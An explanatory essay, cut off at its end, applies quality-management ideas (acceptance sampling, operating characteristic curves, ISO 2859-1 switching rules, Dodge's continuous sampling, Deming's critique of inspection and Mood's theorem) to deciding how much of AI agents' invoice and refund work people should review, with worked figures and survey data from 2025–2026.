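# Inspection versus built-in quality in reviewing the work of AI agents

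## Inspection, built-in quality and the review of agent work

Quality management is concerned with how many defects a product or service contains, how many reach the customer, and what it costs to reduce them. Its practitioners have argued for about a century over two approaches, inspection and built-in quality. Inspection means examining finished work to accept, reject or correct it. Built-in quality means designing the process to prevent defects or catch them at the step where they arise. The argument began in factories, but it now also applies to office and software work because companies give that work to AI agents. These systems use tools to carry out tasks of many steps, with little or no human action between steps, and they can finish work faster than people can read it.

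### A thousand documents a day

Suppose a company's agents process 1,000 supplier invoices a day. For each one, an agent reads the invoice, looks up the order, enters the amount and the account, and files the result. The agents get 3% of the invoices wrong, and a manager has to decide which of the finished ones, if any, a person should check.

A defect is a failure to meet a requirement, such as a wrong amount or a missing tax code. An invoice with at least one defect is defective. The error rate, p, is the share of items that are defective. Here it is 0.03, or about 30 invoices a day. This measure is crude because a misspelled street name counts as much as a large payment to the wrong firm. A batch is a set of items that the manager accepts or rejects together. Here, the natural batch is one day's output.

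She could have people review every invoice. At three minutes each, that would take 50 hours a day, and reviewers would still miss some defective invoices. The detection rate, s, is the share of the defective items a reviewer examines that the reviewer identifies as defective. If s is 0.8 (an illustrative figure), reviewers who check every invoice catch 24 of the 30 defective ones and miss 6. Those 6 are escapes, which are defective items that reach their user because a reviewer missed them or nobody reviewed them.

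Or she could have someone read 50 invoices drawn at random, so that every invoice in the batch has the same chance of selection. Minitab's *Data considerations for Variables Acceptance Sampling (Accept/Reject Lot)* suggests numbering the items and drawing random numbers. The first 50 invoices of the morning would not represent the batch if the agents happen to start with the easy suppliers.

If people review a fraction f of the items and correct whatever they find, the error rate that remains is, on average,

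p × (1 − f × s).

Full review cuts the share of wrong invoices from 3% to 0.6%. Reading fifty a day cuts it only to 2.88%, which leaves about 29 of the 30 wrong invoices in place, so it is nearly useless for keeping them out of the accounts.

### What a sample is for

The same fifty invoices may still be well worth reading, because removing defects is only one of three purposes that a sample can serve.

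The sample can also be used to estimate the error rate. One day's sample gives a poor estimate, because at p = 0.03 there is a 22% chance that it contains no defective invoices. Over twenty working days, the daily samples of fifty add up to 1,000 reviewed invoices, and the estimate will usually be within about one percentage point of the true rate. This assumes that the reviewer misses nothing. A reviewer who finds 80% of the defective invoices will report a rate near 2.4%, and the manager can't correct it unless she knows that the reviewer misses a fifth of them.

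The remaining purpose is detecting change. A process is stable when its results vary within predictable limits because the causes of variation do not change. If the invoice agents are stable at 3%, and their errors arise independently of one another, most days will bring somewhere between 19 and 41 defective invoices, and there is no point in asking what went wrong on the day with 38. Now suppose that a new version of the underlying model triples the error rate to 9%. If the manager investigates whenever the daily fifty include five or more defective invoices, she will get a false alarm on roughly one ordinary day in sixty. After the change the rule will trigger on nearly half of all days, so she should hear of the trouble in about two days. (Control charts are the developed form of this rule.)

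Reviewing fifty invoices a day catches far too few of the bad ones to keep them from going out, but it gives a decent estimate of the error rate over a month and a fairly quick warning when something goes wrong. These three uses are easy to confuse because each involves somebody reading some invoices. A manager might cite a month of reassuring spot checks as proof that bad invoices don't get out, when the checks only estimate how many do. The uses also call for different ways of choosing invoices. To remove errors, she should send reviewers the invoices that look suspicious, but the share of errors among those is a very poor guide to the error rate of the whole batch.

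Acceptance sampling, the classic factory method, does not quite fit these purposes. An inspector draws a random sample from a batch and accepts or rejects the whole batch on the result. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, from the statistics handbook of the US standards institute NIST, places the method midway between no inspection and 100% inspection. It stresses that the main purpose is to decide whether the batch is likely to be acceptable, not to estimate its quality. Acceptance sampling removes defects mostly by sending back bad batches, and hardly at all by catching them in the sample. If about 3% of each day's invoices are wrong, there are no especially bad batches to send back.

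### Outputs and processes

Suppose that 20 of the 30 daily errors come from a single supplier whose form carries two dates, and the agents keep entering the wrong one. If a reviewer only corrects today's invoices, there will be 20 more to correct tomorrow. Adding an instruction about the form, or a check that compares the date with the order, may eliminate the error. Unlike inspection, which acts on the documents, process control acts on what produces them, which for agents means the model, the instructions, the tools and the source data.

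People confuse inspection with built-in quality partly because both use sampling. They differ in what people do with the result. According to NIST, Harold Dodge, who did much to invent acceptance sampling, insisted that a sampling plan deals only with the lot at hand, while quality control works over the long run. It varies the amount of inspection with the producer's record, which encourages the producer to improve.

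In 1924 the physicist Walter Shewhart began interpreting data from the inspection department at Western Electric, which made telephone equipment for AT&T's Bell System. According to *Chapter 1 Introduction Historical Background*, from an online textbook on statistical quality control, he saw that records of past inspection were of little use for predicting the future. He proposed sampling during production, calculating how much variation chance alone would cause, and stopping to look for a reason when a sample fell outside that range. NIST's *How did Statistical Quality Control Begin?* dates his first sketch of a chart for this method to a memorandum of 16 May 1924. At the same company, Dodge and his colleague Harry Romig worked on how many items to inspect in a delivered lot, and had tables for it by 1927. Both methods spread slowly in the United States until the Second World War, when the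 military adopted sampling inspection for what it bought and the U.S. Office of Education funded courses in the new statistics for people from industry.

After the war American manufacturers could sell everything they made, and many stopped using the methods. Japanese manufacturers had a reputation for shoddy goods. In 1950 the Union of Japanese Scientists and Engineers invited W. Edwards Deming, a statistician who had learned from Shewhart, to lecture to company heads as well as engineers. According to the textbook chapter, he taught that better quality lowers costs by reducing rework and waste. The Japanese also added their own ideas. Kaoru Ishikawa developed quality circles, in which foremen and workers learned to solve problems in their own process, and Toyota had its workers stop the line when something looked wrong. By about 1980 American carmakers were losing customers to Japanese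 cars and began to relearn the methods. By then Deming was the best-known critic of relying on inspection.

### How people review agent work in 2026

Companies now review agents' work in roughly four ways, usually in combination: a person approves it, an automated test checks it, another model evaluates it, or a person checks a sample.

Human approval is the most widespread control on agents. The software company Notion, with the investor Amplify Partners and the cloud company Vercel, surveyed 1,053 people who build with AI in May and June 2026. Among those using agents, 65% let them write data with a human in the loop, 25% gave them full autonomy and 10% limited them to reading it. When asked how they control agents, 73% named human approvals and 60% named access controls. In *The 2026 State of AI Engineering*, a talk on the survey, Yaron (2026) compared using these rather blunt controls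 to managing an intern.

Users tend not to keep approving every step. In Anthropic's study of its coding agent, Claude Code, new users used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions and experienced users in over 40%, according to the company's summary, which CFA UK reposted. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have moved from checking each action to watching the run and stepping in, which is closer to process control than to inspection.

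Automated tests work best where the requirements are formal. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 deployed systems for *Measuring Agents in Production*. They describe coding as a rare case because a compiler and a test suite return results within minutes. An AI agent handling insurance may make mistakes that surface only later, as financial losses or delayed approvals for patients. The invoices fall between these two cases. A rule can check that the lines add up to the total, but it can't easily check that the agent put the cost in the right account.

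Model reviewers fill some of that gap. In the simple version, a second model reads the output and scores it. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of the research, points out that such a judge sees only what it is given and cannot fetch a record that would settle the matter. In newer designs, the judge is also an agent and can run checks before it gives a verdict. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by the publisher LeadDev. In that survey, 47% said that their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote, and only 14% had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey.

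Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, including one that automates insurance approvals for clinicians, use spot checks similar to Dodge's. A model scores its confidence in each response. Experts review the low-confidence cases to remove defects, and a random share of the high-confidence ones to find out whether the scores are reliable, which reviewing only low-confidence cases could not show.

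In the same study's survey, 74% of respondents used human review, 52% used model judges and 42% used rule-based checks. Only 31 people answered that question, and they did so in 2025, so the figures show little more than the order of popularity. LangChain, a vendor of agent tools, ran a larger poll in late 2025 for its *State of Agent Engineering*, with 1,340 responses. Human review also ranked above model judges there, at 59.8% to 53.3%. Among respondents with agents in production, 22.8% ran no evaluations.

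These surveys count who reviews but provide little evidence of how well they do it. In the LeadDev survey, which Inc. Russia published, 82% of respondents said that people still check most or all AI-written code by hand, yet 58% said that they grasp only the general intent of the code and not the details. Only 22% track escapes (defects discovered after release), while 30% track how many tokens (the units of text in which model providers bill) their models consume. Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (2026) reports that more than half of the IT professionals surveyed by the software company Splunk had no way to measure whether agents diagnose faults correctly.

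Review also takes a lot of time. The closest evidence to the invoice example is a poll of 270 chief financial officers by the software company Datarails, reported in ITPro's *Finance teams are wasting a quarter of their week checking AI slop*. The poll estimates that finance teams spend 26% of their working week on checking, and only 5% of the officers would send their board an AI-produced financial report that no person had reviewed. This is a vendor's poll and probably a loose estimate, but a company whose finance team spends a quarter of its week on checking has good reason to ask whether it could check less.

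### Three views, and where they part

On one view, a manager who knows roughly how good the agents' work is, and who samples it properly, can keep errors at an acceptable level while people read a small part of the output. Factories and armies bought goods this way for decades, and sampling plans state the risks that buyer and seller each take.

Advocates of built-in quality reply that review comes too late, because by the time anyone reads an invoice, the agent has already made the error, and it will make the same one again. They would spend the reviewers' hours on narrowing tasks, improving source data, adding checks inside the workflow and building agents that stop when something looks wrong. Many builders already act on something like this view. Pan and colleagues found that 68% of deployed agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes.

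Sceptics doubt that either tradition applies to reviewing agents' work. A factory makes near-identical parts on a machine that wears slowly, and checks them against a drawing that gives the tolerances. An agent's tasks vary, its model may change overnight, and two competent reviewers may disagree about whether its work is defective.

Much of this dispute depends on facts, including the detection rate, s. If s for the invoices is 0.4 instead of 0.8, full review lets 18 bad ones through each day instead of 6, and a sample makes the agents look far better than they are. It matters just as much whether people, tests and models miss the same defects, because a second check adds little if it misses what the first one missed. It is equally important whether anyone can estimate how many defects all of them missed.

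The right sample size also depends on how stable the error rate is. An average of 30 bad invoices a day could mean about 30 every day, or 29 clean days and then one with 900, in which case last month's sample doesn't predict tomorrow's errors. Cost matters too, both of reviewing and of the errors that reviewers miss. A bookkeeper can fix a wrong account code in a few minutes at the end of the quarter, but a payment to a fraudster's bank account may be gone by evening. A manager whose 30 bad invoices include both kinds of error can't choose a sample size from the error rate alone.

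## The case for sampling finished work

The manager of the invoice agents wants her staff to read fewer invoices, and she wants to know the risk of allowing it. Acceptance sampling gives her a rule for each day's batch and the probability that the rule will pass a bad batch or hold up a good one. Dodge and Romig (1929), in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, developed it for a buyer deciding whether to accept a producer's lot. They used probability theory to place a "definite barrier" in the path of defective material at the lowest inspection cost. In *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, Dodge and Romig (1941) credited their tables with important savings in the Bell System, though they were judging their own work.

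Sometimes a buyer has little choice but to sample. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a chapter of an online textbook, grants that only 100% inspection can show that every item meets the standard. But full inspection may take more effort than it is worth, and it is impossible when the test destroys the item. Office work has a similar limit. A reviewer could confirm an invoice by phoning the supplier, but few suppliers would put up with a call about every invoice.

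### How often a batch passes

The simplest plan consists of two numbers. The sample size, n, is how many items the reviewers read, and the acceptance number, c, is the largest number of defective items they may find and still accept the batch. Suppose the manager sets n = 50 and c = 1. Each day her staff read 50 of the 1,000 invoices, drawn at random. They accept the day's batch if they find at most one defective invoice, which they correct, and reject the batch if they find two or more.

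To work out how often a day's work will pass, assume that every invoice has the same probability p of being defective, whatever happens to the others. The probability that all 50 are sound is then (1 − p)^50. The probability that one particular invoice is defective and the other 49 are sound is p(1 − p)^49, and any of the 50 could be the bad one. The acceptance probability is therefore

Pa = (1 − p)^50 + 50p(1 − p)^49.

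At p = 0.03 the two terms are 0.218 and 0.337, so the plan accepts about 56% of batches. It accepts about 91% at p = 1%, 28% at 5% and 3% at 10%. For other plans the same reasoning gives the binomial formula

Pa = Σ C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n − i), summed from i = 0 to c,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n items are defective.

This formula describes batches from a process that produces defects at a constant rate p. For a single batch with exactly 30 defective invoices among its 1,000, the correct formula is the hypergeometric, which accounts for reviewers drawing invoices without replacing them. It gives 55% instead of 56%, a difference the manager can ignore.

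### Two kinds of mistake

The operating characteristic (OC) curve plots the probability of accepting a batch against its true error rate. A buyer would like the curve to drop vertically at the agreed error rate, with every batch accepted up to that rate and none accepted beyond it. Only full inspection by someone who never makes a mistake would produce that shape. Any sample produces a slope, so the buyer risks accepting a batch that is worse than agreed, and the producer risks having an acceptable batch rejected.

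The producer's risk is the probability that the buyer rejects a batch with an acceptable error rate, and the consumer's risk is the probability that the buyer accepts a batch with an intolerable one. According to *Attribute Sampling Plans*, the two sides conventionally design a plan for a producer's risk of 5% and a consumer's risk of 10%. Under the manager's plan, the producer's risk is 5% when the error rate is about 0.7%, and the consumer's risk is 10% when the error rate is about 7.6%. Between those rates, the outcome depends largely on chance, and at 3.3% she is about as likely to accept a batch as to reject it.

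So a sample of fifty is enough to separate a good day from a terrible one, but it doesn't reliably separate a 1% defect rate from 3%. To accept 95% of batches at 1% and only 10% at 3%, she would need to read about 390 invoices and accept the batch if no more than seven were defective. In a similar textbook example, with a lot of 500 items, a plan that separates 5% from 15% needs a sample of 51, and one that separates 5% from 8% at the same nominal risks needs 226.

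Double sampling reduces the work somewhat. Reviewers read a small first sample, accept or reject the lot if the result is clear, and read a second sample only if it isn't. For a lot of 1,000, the textbook compares a single sample of 134 with a first sample of 88 followed, if needed, by a second of 88. Both plans accept a lot with 5% defective items about 8% of the time. At an error rate of 1%, reviewers using the double plan would read about 106 items on average, because they would usually stop after the first sample.

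The acceptance quality limit, or AQL, is the highest error rate that buyer and producer agree to accept as the producer's average over many lots. The final draft of the current international standard, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2025), defines it as the "worst tolerable quality level" and applies the term only within a scheme that tightens or stops sampling when results are poor. *ISO 2859-1:2026*, a blog post by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), explains an AQL of 1% as allowing no more than one defective item per hundred in the lot. No sampling plan can guarantee that for a single lot, and the manager's plan passes more than half of the days on which three invoices in a hundred are wrong.

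### Sample size and the fraction sampled

People who hear that a company checks 50 of 1,000 invoices tend to object that 5% is very little. The fraction hardly matters. The precision of an estimated error rate depends on its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, which is

√(p(1 − p)/n) × √((N − n)/(N − 1)),

where N is the size of the batch. Batch size appears only in the second factor, which stays close to 1 unless the sample takes up a large part of the batch. With p = 3% and n = 50, the standard error is 2.35 percentage points for a batch of 1,000 and 2.41 for a batch of 100,000. To halve it, the manager has to read about four times as many invoices.

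A rule such as "check 5% of everything" therefore gives too little information about small batches and more than necessary about large ones. Five per cent of a 200-invoice batch is ten invoices. If 3% of the batch is wrong, there is about a 73% chance that all ten will be correct. Five per cent of a 100,000-invoice batch is 5,000 invoices, which would take 250 hours to read at three minutes each. The estimated error rate would be accurate to about a quarter of a percentage point.

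A large part of sampling's appeal for agent work is that the sample can stay the same size as volume grows, and volume can grow a hundredfold without anyone hiring a clerk. The manager could go from 1,000 invoices a day to 100,000 and still spend two and a half hours a day on the same plan, with the same risks per batch. But each mistaken acceptance would then let through a hundred times as many bad invoices. The 100,000 would also have to come from one process with one error rate, since a sample of fifty invoices can't represent five agents doing different jobs.

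### What gets through when people correct rejected batches

Unlike a buyer, who can send a rejected lot back to the factory, the manager has nowhere to return a rejected batch of invoices, so her staff read the other 950 and correct the errors they find. *Attribute Sampling Plans* calls this rectification and notes that companies often use it for records they produce and inspect in-house.

The error rate that remains, on average over many batches, is the average outgoing quality, or AOQ. When the staff reject a batch they correct everything, so no errors remain (if they miss nothing, which is a generous assumption about human reviewers). When they accept one, which happens with probability Pa, the N − n invoices that nobody read still contain p(N − n) defective ones on average. Dividing by the batch size gives

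AOQ = Pa × p × (N − n)/N.

At p = 3% this is 0.555 × 0.03 × 0.95, or about 1.6%. To achieve that rate, her staff read an average of n + (1 − Pa)(N − n) invoices a day, which is 472 at p = 3%.

| True error rate | Error rate after correction | Invoices read per day, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 135 |
| 2% | 1.4% | 301 |
| 3% | 1.6% | 472 |
| 5% | 1.3% | 735 |
| 10% | 0.3% | 968 |

The middle column rises and then falls. Few errors remain when the agents do good work, because they make few, and when they do bad work, because the staff reject and correct nearly every batch. The peak is called the average outgoing quality limit, or AOQL. For this plan it is about 1.6%, and it occurs at an error rate near 3.2%, which is close to the rate of the manager's agents. Whatever the agents' steady error rate, the long-run average after correction can't exceed this limit. A looser plan has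 a higher limit. The textbook's example, which allows two defective items in a sample of 50 from a lot of 2,000, has a limit of about 2.7%.

This guarantee is less impressive when the error rate never changes. At a constant 3%, reading 472 randomly chosen invoices a day would do just as well, because the defects in a sample then carry no information about the rest of the batch (Mood's theorem). Sampling is worthwhile when some batches are much worse than others. Suppose the agents get 1% of invoices wrong on nine days out of ten, but on the tenth a supplier changes its form and they get 20% wrong. The average error rate is 2.9%, close to the earlier 3%. The plan now accepts most of the good days and practically none of the bad ones. Her staff read an average of about 221 invoices a day and the error rate falls to about 0.8%, both about half of what they were at a constant 3%. Reading 221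 every day would lower the error rate only to about 2.3%.

Western Electric used sampling tables from Bell Telephone Laboratories, where Dodge and Romig worked. In a text on inspection procedures, the company described acceptance inspection in much this way. If the engineers have controlled the process well, the product should pass without delay, and if their controls have failed, inspectors have to intervene.

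### Putting pressure on the producer

Advocates of sampling also claim that it improves the work itself. A supplier whose lots are rejected loses money and so has a reason to do better. The final draft of ISO 2859-1, the international standard for this kind of sampling, gives the standard's purpose as using the "economic and psychological pressure" of rejection to keep the producer's average quality at the AQL or better.

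Sampling finished work may be the only way a small buyer can control quality. In the early 1980s, according to *Attribute Sampling Plans*, Ford required its suppliers to show that their production processes were under statistical control, and it bought enough parts to enforce the requirement. Smaller manufacturers couldn't make such demands, but they could sample what arrived and return the bad lots. Most companies that run agents on another firm's model are in a similar position. They can't inspect how the developer trained the model, but they can measure how well it handles their own work, such as processing invoices.

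It is less clear who feels the pressure, since rejecting a batch of invoices does nothing to an agent. It can affect the people who write the agent's instructions and maintain its tools, whom the standard can treat as the supplier. *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1* (Vandenbemden, 2026) explains that the term "supplier" now covers internal suppliers who pass work from one process to another. Each rejected batch means 950 more invoices to read, or about 47 hours of work. If the automation team has to provide those hours, it has a strong reason to find out why the agents keep misreading the dates, but that pressure disappears if the accounts department does the extra reading instead.

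Switching rules supply the rest of the pressure. The current edition, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), starts with normal inspection and changes the severity according to recent results. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* charts the thresholds, probably from the 1999 edition, since it leaves out a step that the new one added:

- From normal to tightened inspection, when the inspectors reject two out of five or fewer consecutive batches.
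- From tightened back to normal, when they accept five batches in a row.
- From tightened to no sampling at all, when they have rejected five batches during tightened inspection. The producer then has to improve the process before sampling can resume.
- From normal to reduced inspection, when a running score based on recent results reaches 30, and back to normal after one rejection.

Suppose the manager adopts these rules, with her plan of 50 invoices as normal inspection. For tightened inspection, her staff read 80 invoices and still allow only one defective. At a steady error rate of 3%, they would reject 44% of batches under the normal plan, and she would move to tightened inspection after about five working days on average. They would then reject about 70% of batches and reach the fifth rejection about seven working days later. After roughly two and a half weeks, the rules would therefore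 require her to stop using samples to accept the agents' work. At a steady 1%, leaving reduced inspection aside, she would move to tightened inspection about once in 47 working days and return to normal from it nearly nine times out of ten. The rules thus lead to very different outcomes over a month for two error rates that are hard to distinguish from a single sample of 50.

The 2026 edition adds skip-lot inspection, in which inspectors accept some batches unseen. According to the final draft, a producer has to qualify for it, and the last ten batches must have met set criteria. The inspectors then examine two batches in five, chosen at random. For the manager, this would cut the average number of invoices checked from 50 a day to 20, but it would also slow her response to a sudden change. If a new version of the model raised the error rate to 9%, her staff would reject the first bad batch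 95% of the time with daily samples of 50. Under skip-lot inspection, they would take between two and three days on average to make their first rejection.

The standard covers data, records and administrative procedures, among other things, and *What is BS ISO 2859-1*, a guide from the British standards body BSI, recommends it for sampling large datasets in regulated fields. Invoice processing fits that description reasonably well. But the scheme assumes a continuing series of batches from one producer using one production process, and ISO tells users with several processes to apply it to each separately. A new model version is arguably a new process. If so, the manager should return to normal inspection on the day of the upgrade, however good the previous ten batches were.

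### Sampling without batches

Many agents work on a stream of tasks that has no natural batches. Suppose an online shop's agents decide refund requests as they arrive. The shop could treat each hour's or day's decisions as a batch, but by the time reviewers rejected a batch, the agents would already have sent the money.

In 1943 Dodge published a plan for production of this kind, now known as CSP-1. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes how it works. The inspector examines every unit until a set number in a row, i, are free of defects, then examines only a fraction, f, of the units. The inspector returns to examining every unit as soon as a defective one is found.

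Suppose the shop sets i = 100 and f = one in ten. A person reads every refund decision until 100 in a row are correct, and then reads a random tenth of them until one turns out to be wrong. A spell of full review lasts, on average,

(1 − q^i)/(p × q^i) decisions, where q = 1 − p,

and a spell of sampling lasts 1/(f × p). If the agents get 1% of decisions wrong, these come to 173 and 1,000. In a full cycle of 1,173 decisions, the reviewers read all of the 173 and about 100 of the 1,000, which is 23% of the total. If the error rate rises to 3%, the spells last 668 and 333 decisions and the reviewers read 70%. The amount of review follows the quality of the work without anyone having to decide on it.

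If reviewers correct every error they find before the refund goes out, the remaining error rate is about 0.8% when the true rate is 1% and 0.9% when it is 3%. The highest it can average at any true rate, the AOQL, is about 1.1%. Reviewers still learn of problems late, because during sampling an average of nine wrong decisions go out before they find one. That average depends only on f, the fraction of decisions sampled. The shop can lower it by sampling more, but better agents would only spread the nine errors over more decisions.

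Dodge's calculation assumed a process in statistical control. Derman, Johns and Lieberman, in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, define this as a constant probability that an item is defective, with every item independent of the rest. Errors on refund decisions may well come in clusters, for example after a change in the returns policy. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees an upper limit without that assumption, though the limit can be much higher. Suppose the agents make no mistakes while people read every decision, and nothing but mistakes once sampling begins. The reviewers would read 100 correct decisions, and then the agents would make an average of ten wrong ones before the reviewers caught one. Nine missed errors in every 110 decisions is about 8%, against the 1.1% limit the shop thought it had. An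 ordinary process is unlikely to behave so badly, but the shop should treat 1.1% as an estimate that depends on its errors being spread out.

### Rare errors

Sampling is at its weakest when the acceptable error rate is very low. Suppose the manager wants to show that fewer than 1% of invoices are wrong, and her staff find no defects in the sample. If the true rate were 1%, a sample of n invoices would be free of defects with probability 0.99^n. For 95% confidence this has to be 5% or less, so

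n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) = 298.07,

which means that they have to read 299 invoices without finding a defect. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, they need 2,995. As a rule of thumb, the sample has to be about three divided by the rate. If one of the invoices turns out to be wrong, 299 is no longer enough, and the bound of 1% takes 473. If reviewers find only four defective invoices in five, even a clean result takes 373.

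At fifty invoices a day, her staff would need six working days to establish the 1% bound and sixty to establish the 0.1% bound, and the agents would have to stay the same throughout. Sixty days is already difficult, because few companies leave a model and its instructions unchanged for three months.

For an error such as a payment to a fraudster's account, even a rate of 0.1% would be far too high. Suppose it happens once in 10,000 invoices, or once every ten working days. A daily sample of fifty has a one in twenty chance of including the bad invoice, so the staff would see about one every 200 working days and miss the other nineteen. To show with a random sample that the rate is below one in 10,000, they would have to read 29,956 invoices without finding a case, which is nearly six working weeks' output. They would do much better to read every invoice on which the supplier's bank details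 have changed.

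## The case against relying on inspection

All of these plans treat the agents' error rate as fixed and determine only which invoices people should read. Deming thought managers should ask why the invoices are wrong. The third of his fourteen points in *Out of the Crisis*, a 1980s book (published in Spanish as *Calidad, productividad y competitividad*, 1989), begins "Cease dependence on inspection to achieve quality", as worded in the Institute for Manufacturing's *Deming's 14 points*. He advised building quality into the product so that mass inspection is unnecessary.

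### Deming's objections and his exceptions

Deming's main objection was that inspection comes too late. By the time an inspector sees a product, its quality is already in it, and the inspector can only sort the good from the bad. Hunter, in *Inspection is too late*, points out that Deming credited Harold Dodge with the best-known version of this objection, "You can not inspect quality into a product". Dodge is a slightly odd source, since he co-authored the sampling tables, but he had always treated judging a lot and controlling a process as separate jobs.

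Deming called routine inspection of every item a way of planning for defects, since a company that needs it has accepted that its process can't meet the specifications. The company pays to make the bad item, find it, and repair or scrap it, while the process keeps making more. Curious Cat's *Cease Dependence on Inspection* repeats Deming's joke about this, in which one person burns the toast and another scrapes it. Deming also described repairs falling behind, with defective items piling up until somebody ran short of parts and used them unrepaired.

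Deming also thought that extra inspectors could make matters worse, because each relies on the others. An inspector at a plant that required five signatures for a critical part told him that the first inspector examined the part and signed, and the other four signed because they assumed the first had done the job. Deming's friend David Chambers knew of a printer whose books were full of errors even though its staff read every proof eleven times. A clerk who knows that a model has already checked an invoice may be tempted to sign without checking it.

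The fullest example is a factory that Deming and Chambers studied for about three weeks and gave the pseudonym Nightingale. Every finished item went through final inspection twice, yet 7.5% of the items that reached customers had a major defect. The company paid its operators by the piece, so they had little reason to stop over a doubtful item. Inspectors repaired small defects themselves when they had time, and supervisors let larger ones through to keep the line supplied. The consultants concluded that the company was in effect paying its operators to make defects, and told the managers that it could produce goods with the same defect rate for less money.

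Something similar could easily happen with the invoices if the clerks quietly correct each wrong account code, because the team that maintains the agents would never hear about the errors. But Nightingale is only one factory, described by consultants who worked for it, and its inspectors were barely inspecting. The consultants also recommended keeping some inspection, with fewer inspectors who would examine randomly chosen items and report their findings to the people who could act on them.

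In another of Deming's cases, retold in the University of Auckland's *SAGE Notes*, a process produced defective items at a steady rate. He suspected that neither the workers nor the inspectors knew what counted as acceptable work. Managers wrote clearer definitions, and seven weeks later the output of good items was up 6%. Deming had already argued in his 1975 paper *Probability as a Basis for Action* that words such as "safe" and "on time" are useless in business until someone defines them in statistical terms. An instruction to charge each cost to "the right account" has the same weakness, and an agent is less likely than a new clerk to ask what it means.

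The third point has exceptions, including one for work much like the invoices. Deming accepted that when mistakes are both inevitable and intolerable, people have to separate the good items from the bad. His examples were complex integrated circuits and the paperwork and calculations of a bank or an insurance company. Curious Cat adds safety-critical work. So a manager can't cite Deming as a reason to stop reviewing invoices, though Deming would have objected to a manager who did nothing except review them.

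Deming could be stubborn about the order of improvements. A supervisor in a state office that issued car ownership papers told him that typing errors cost the state a million dollars a year, even though she believed only one error in seven came back for correction. For $10,000 she could buy software that would flag inconsistencies as the typist filled in the form. Deming thought the office should first redesign the form and train the typists, and buy the software only when it was no longer needed. By her figures, the software would have paid for itself in about four days, so it is hard to see why she should have waited.

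### Crosby and Juran

Philip Crosby, who ran quality control for the conglomerate ITT, reached a similar conclusion in *Quality Is Free* (1979). He defined quality as conformance to requirements and held that zero defects was the only acceptable standard. Inspectors find errors after the company has paid to make them, so the company should spend its money on prevention. Crosby thought an acceptance quality limit of 1% amounted to permission to get one item in a hundred wrong.

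Deming also preferred prevention, but he disliked zero defects as a target. In the tenth of his points, as listed by the Institute for Manufacturing, he rejects slogans that ask the workforce for zero defects. He told one client who had appeals for perfect work on the walls that employees saw these appeals as a cruel joke, because management gave them faulty materials and broken machines. Crosby protested that he had meant zero defects as a standard for managers, not as a poster campaign.

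Executives around 1950 had often heard that defects were expensive but had seen little evidence, according to *Quality Management Systems*, a chapter of an online textbook. Joseph Juran, who had begun his career in inspection at Western Electric, tried to supply that evidence in his 1951 *Quality Control Handbook*. He separated avoidable costs, such as scrap, rework and complaints, from the unavoidable costs of reaching a given level of quality, which include prevention, sampling and inspection. He accepted inspection as a worthwhile expense up to a point. By his reasoning, a company should keep spending on prevention and inspection as long as each extra dollar saves more than a dollar of failures, so the best error rate may be above zero. Brock University's *Cost Management Through A Quality Management Systems* still teaches cost minimisation and zero defects as two distinct approaches.

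Deming complained that Western companies stopped improving quality once the visible figures made the return look doubtful, while Japanese companies carried on and gained customers. The visible figures do leave out a lot, such as the discount a supplier stops offering after a third late payment. Still, the manager has to decide whether her engineer should spend next week fixing misspelled street names or wrong bank details, and Juran's method gives her a way to choose.

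### The red beads

Deming used a demonstration at his seminars to show why he blamed the process. A box held 4,000 beads, 800 of them red and the rest white. Each of six volunteers dipped in a paddle with 50 holes and drew out a day's production, in which the red beads were defects. Two inspectors counted the red beads independently, a chief inspector compared their counts, and a recorder wrote down the result. Deming, playing the foreman, praised the volunteer with the fewest red beads, scolded the one with the most, put up slogans and eventually dismissed the poorest performers. None of this had any effect, because the volunteers had no control over the beads in the box.

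If each paddle is a random draw, it holds ten red beads on average, and almost always between two and 18. Over four days, the best and worst of six volunteers will differ by about 14 red beads on average through chance alone. A foreman who sees 33 red beads beside one name and 47 beside another will probably conclude that one worker is careful and the other careless.

The demonstration shows that a process can produce large differences between people who work equally well, and that counting defects more carefully does nothing to reduce them. It can't show how common such processes are, because Deming designed it to make the volunteers equal. The Deming Institute quotes his estimate that 94% of troubles belong to the system and 6% to something special, but he based this on experience and offered no count to support it. The experiment also doesn't prove that inspection fails to protect customers.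 If the inspectors could swap each red bead for a white one, every paddle would leave the stage without a defect, at some expense.

The lesson applies best to copies of the same agent. If six copies handle similar invoices, ranking them by last week's errors repeats the foreman's mistake. Comparing two different models makes sense because they may have different error rates, like two boxes with different shares of red beads.

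### Mood's theorem

Another objection to acceptance sampling is mathematical. The statistician Alexander Mood proved in 1943 that if defects arise independently and at a constant rate, the number of defective items in a sample carries no information about the number in the rest of the batch.

The manager's batch has 1,000 invoices, each wrong with probability p, and q = 1 − p. Her staff read 50 at random. x is the number of wrong invoices among those 50, and y is the number among the other 950.

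1. The probability that the whole batch contains x + y wrong invoices is C(1000, x + y) p^(x + y) q^(1000 − x − y).
2. Given that total, the probability that exactly x of them fall in the sample is C(x + y, x) × C(1000 − x − y, 50 − x) / C(1000, 50).
3. Multiplying the two gives the probability of x and y together. Most of the factorials cancel, which leaves

[C(50, x) p^x q^(50 − x)] × [C(950, y) p^y q^(950 − y)].

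The first bracket contains only x and the second only y, so the two numbers are independent. At p = 3%, the 950 unread invoices include 28.5 wrong ones on average, whether the reviewers found none in the sample or five. The unread invoices are therefore no worse on average on the days she rejects a batch than on the days she accepts one, so she would do equally well choosing the days for full review at random.

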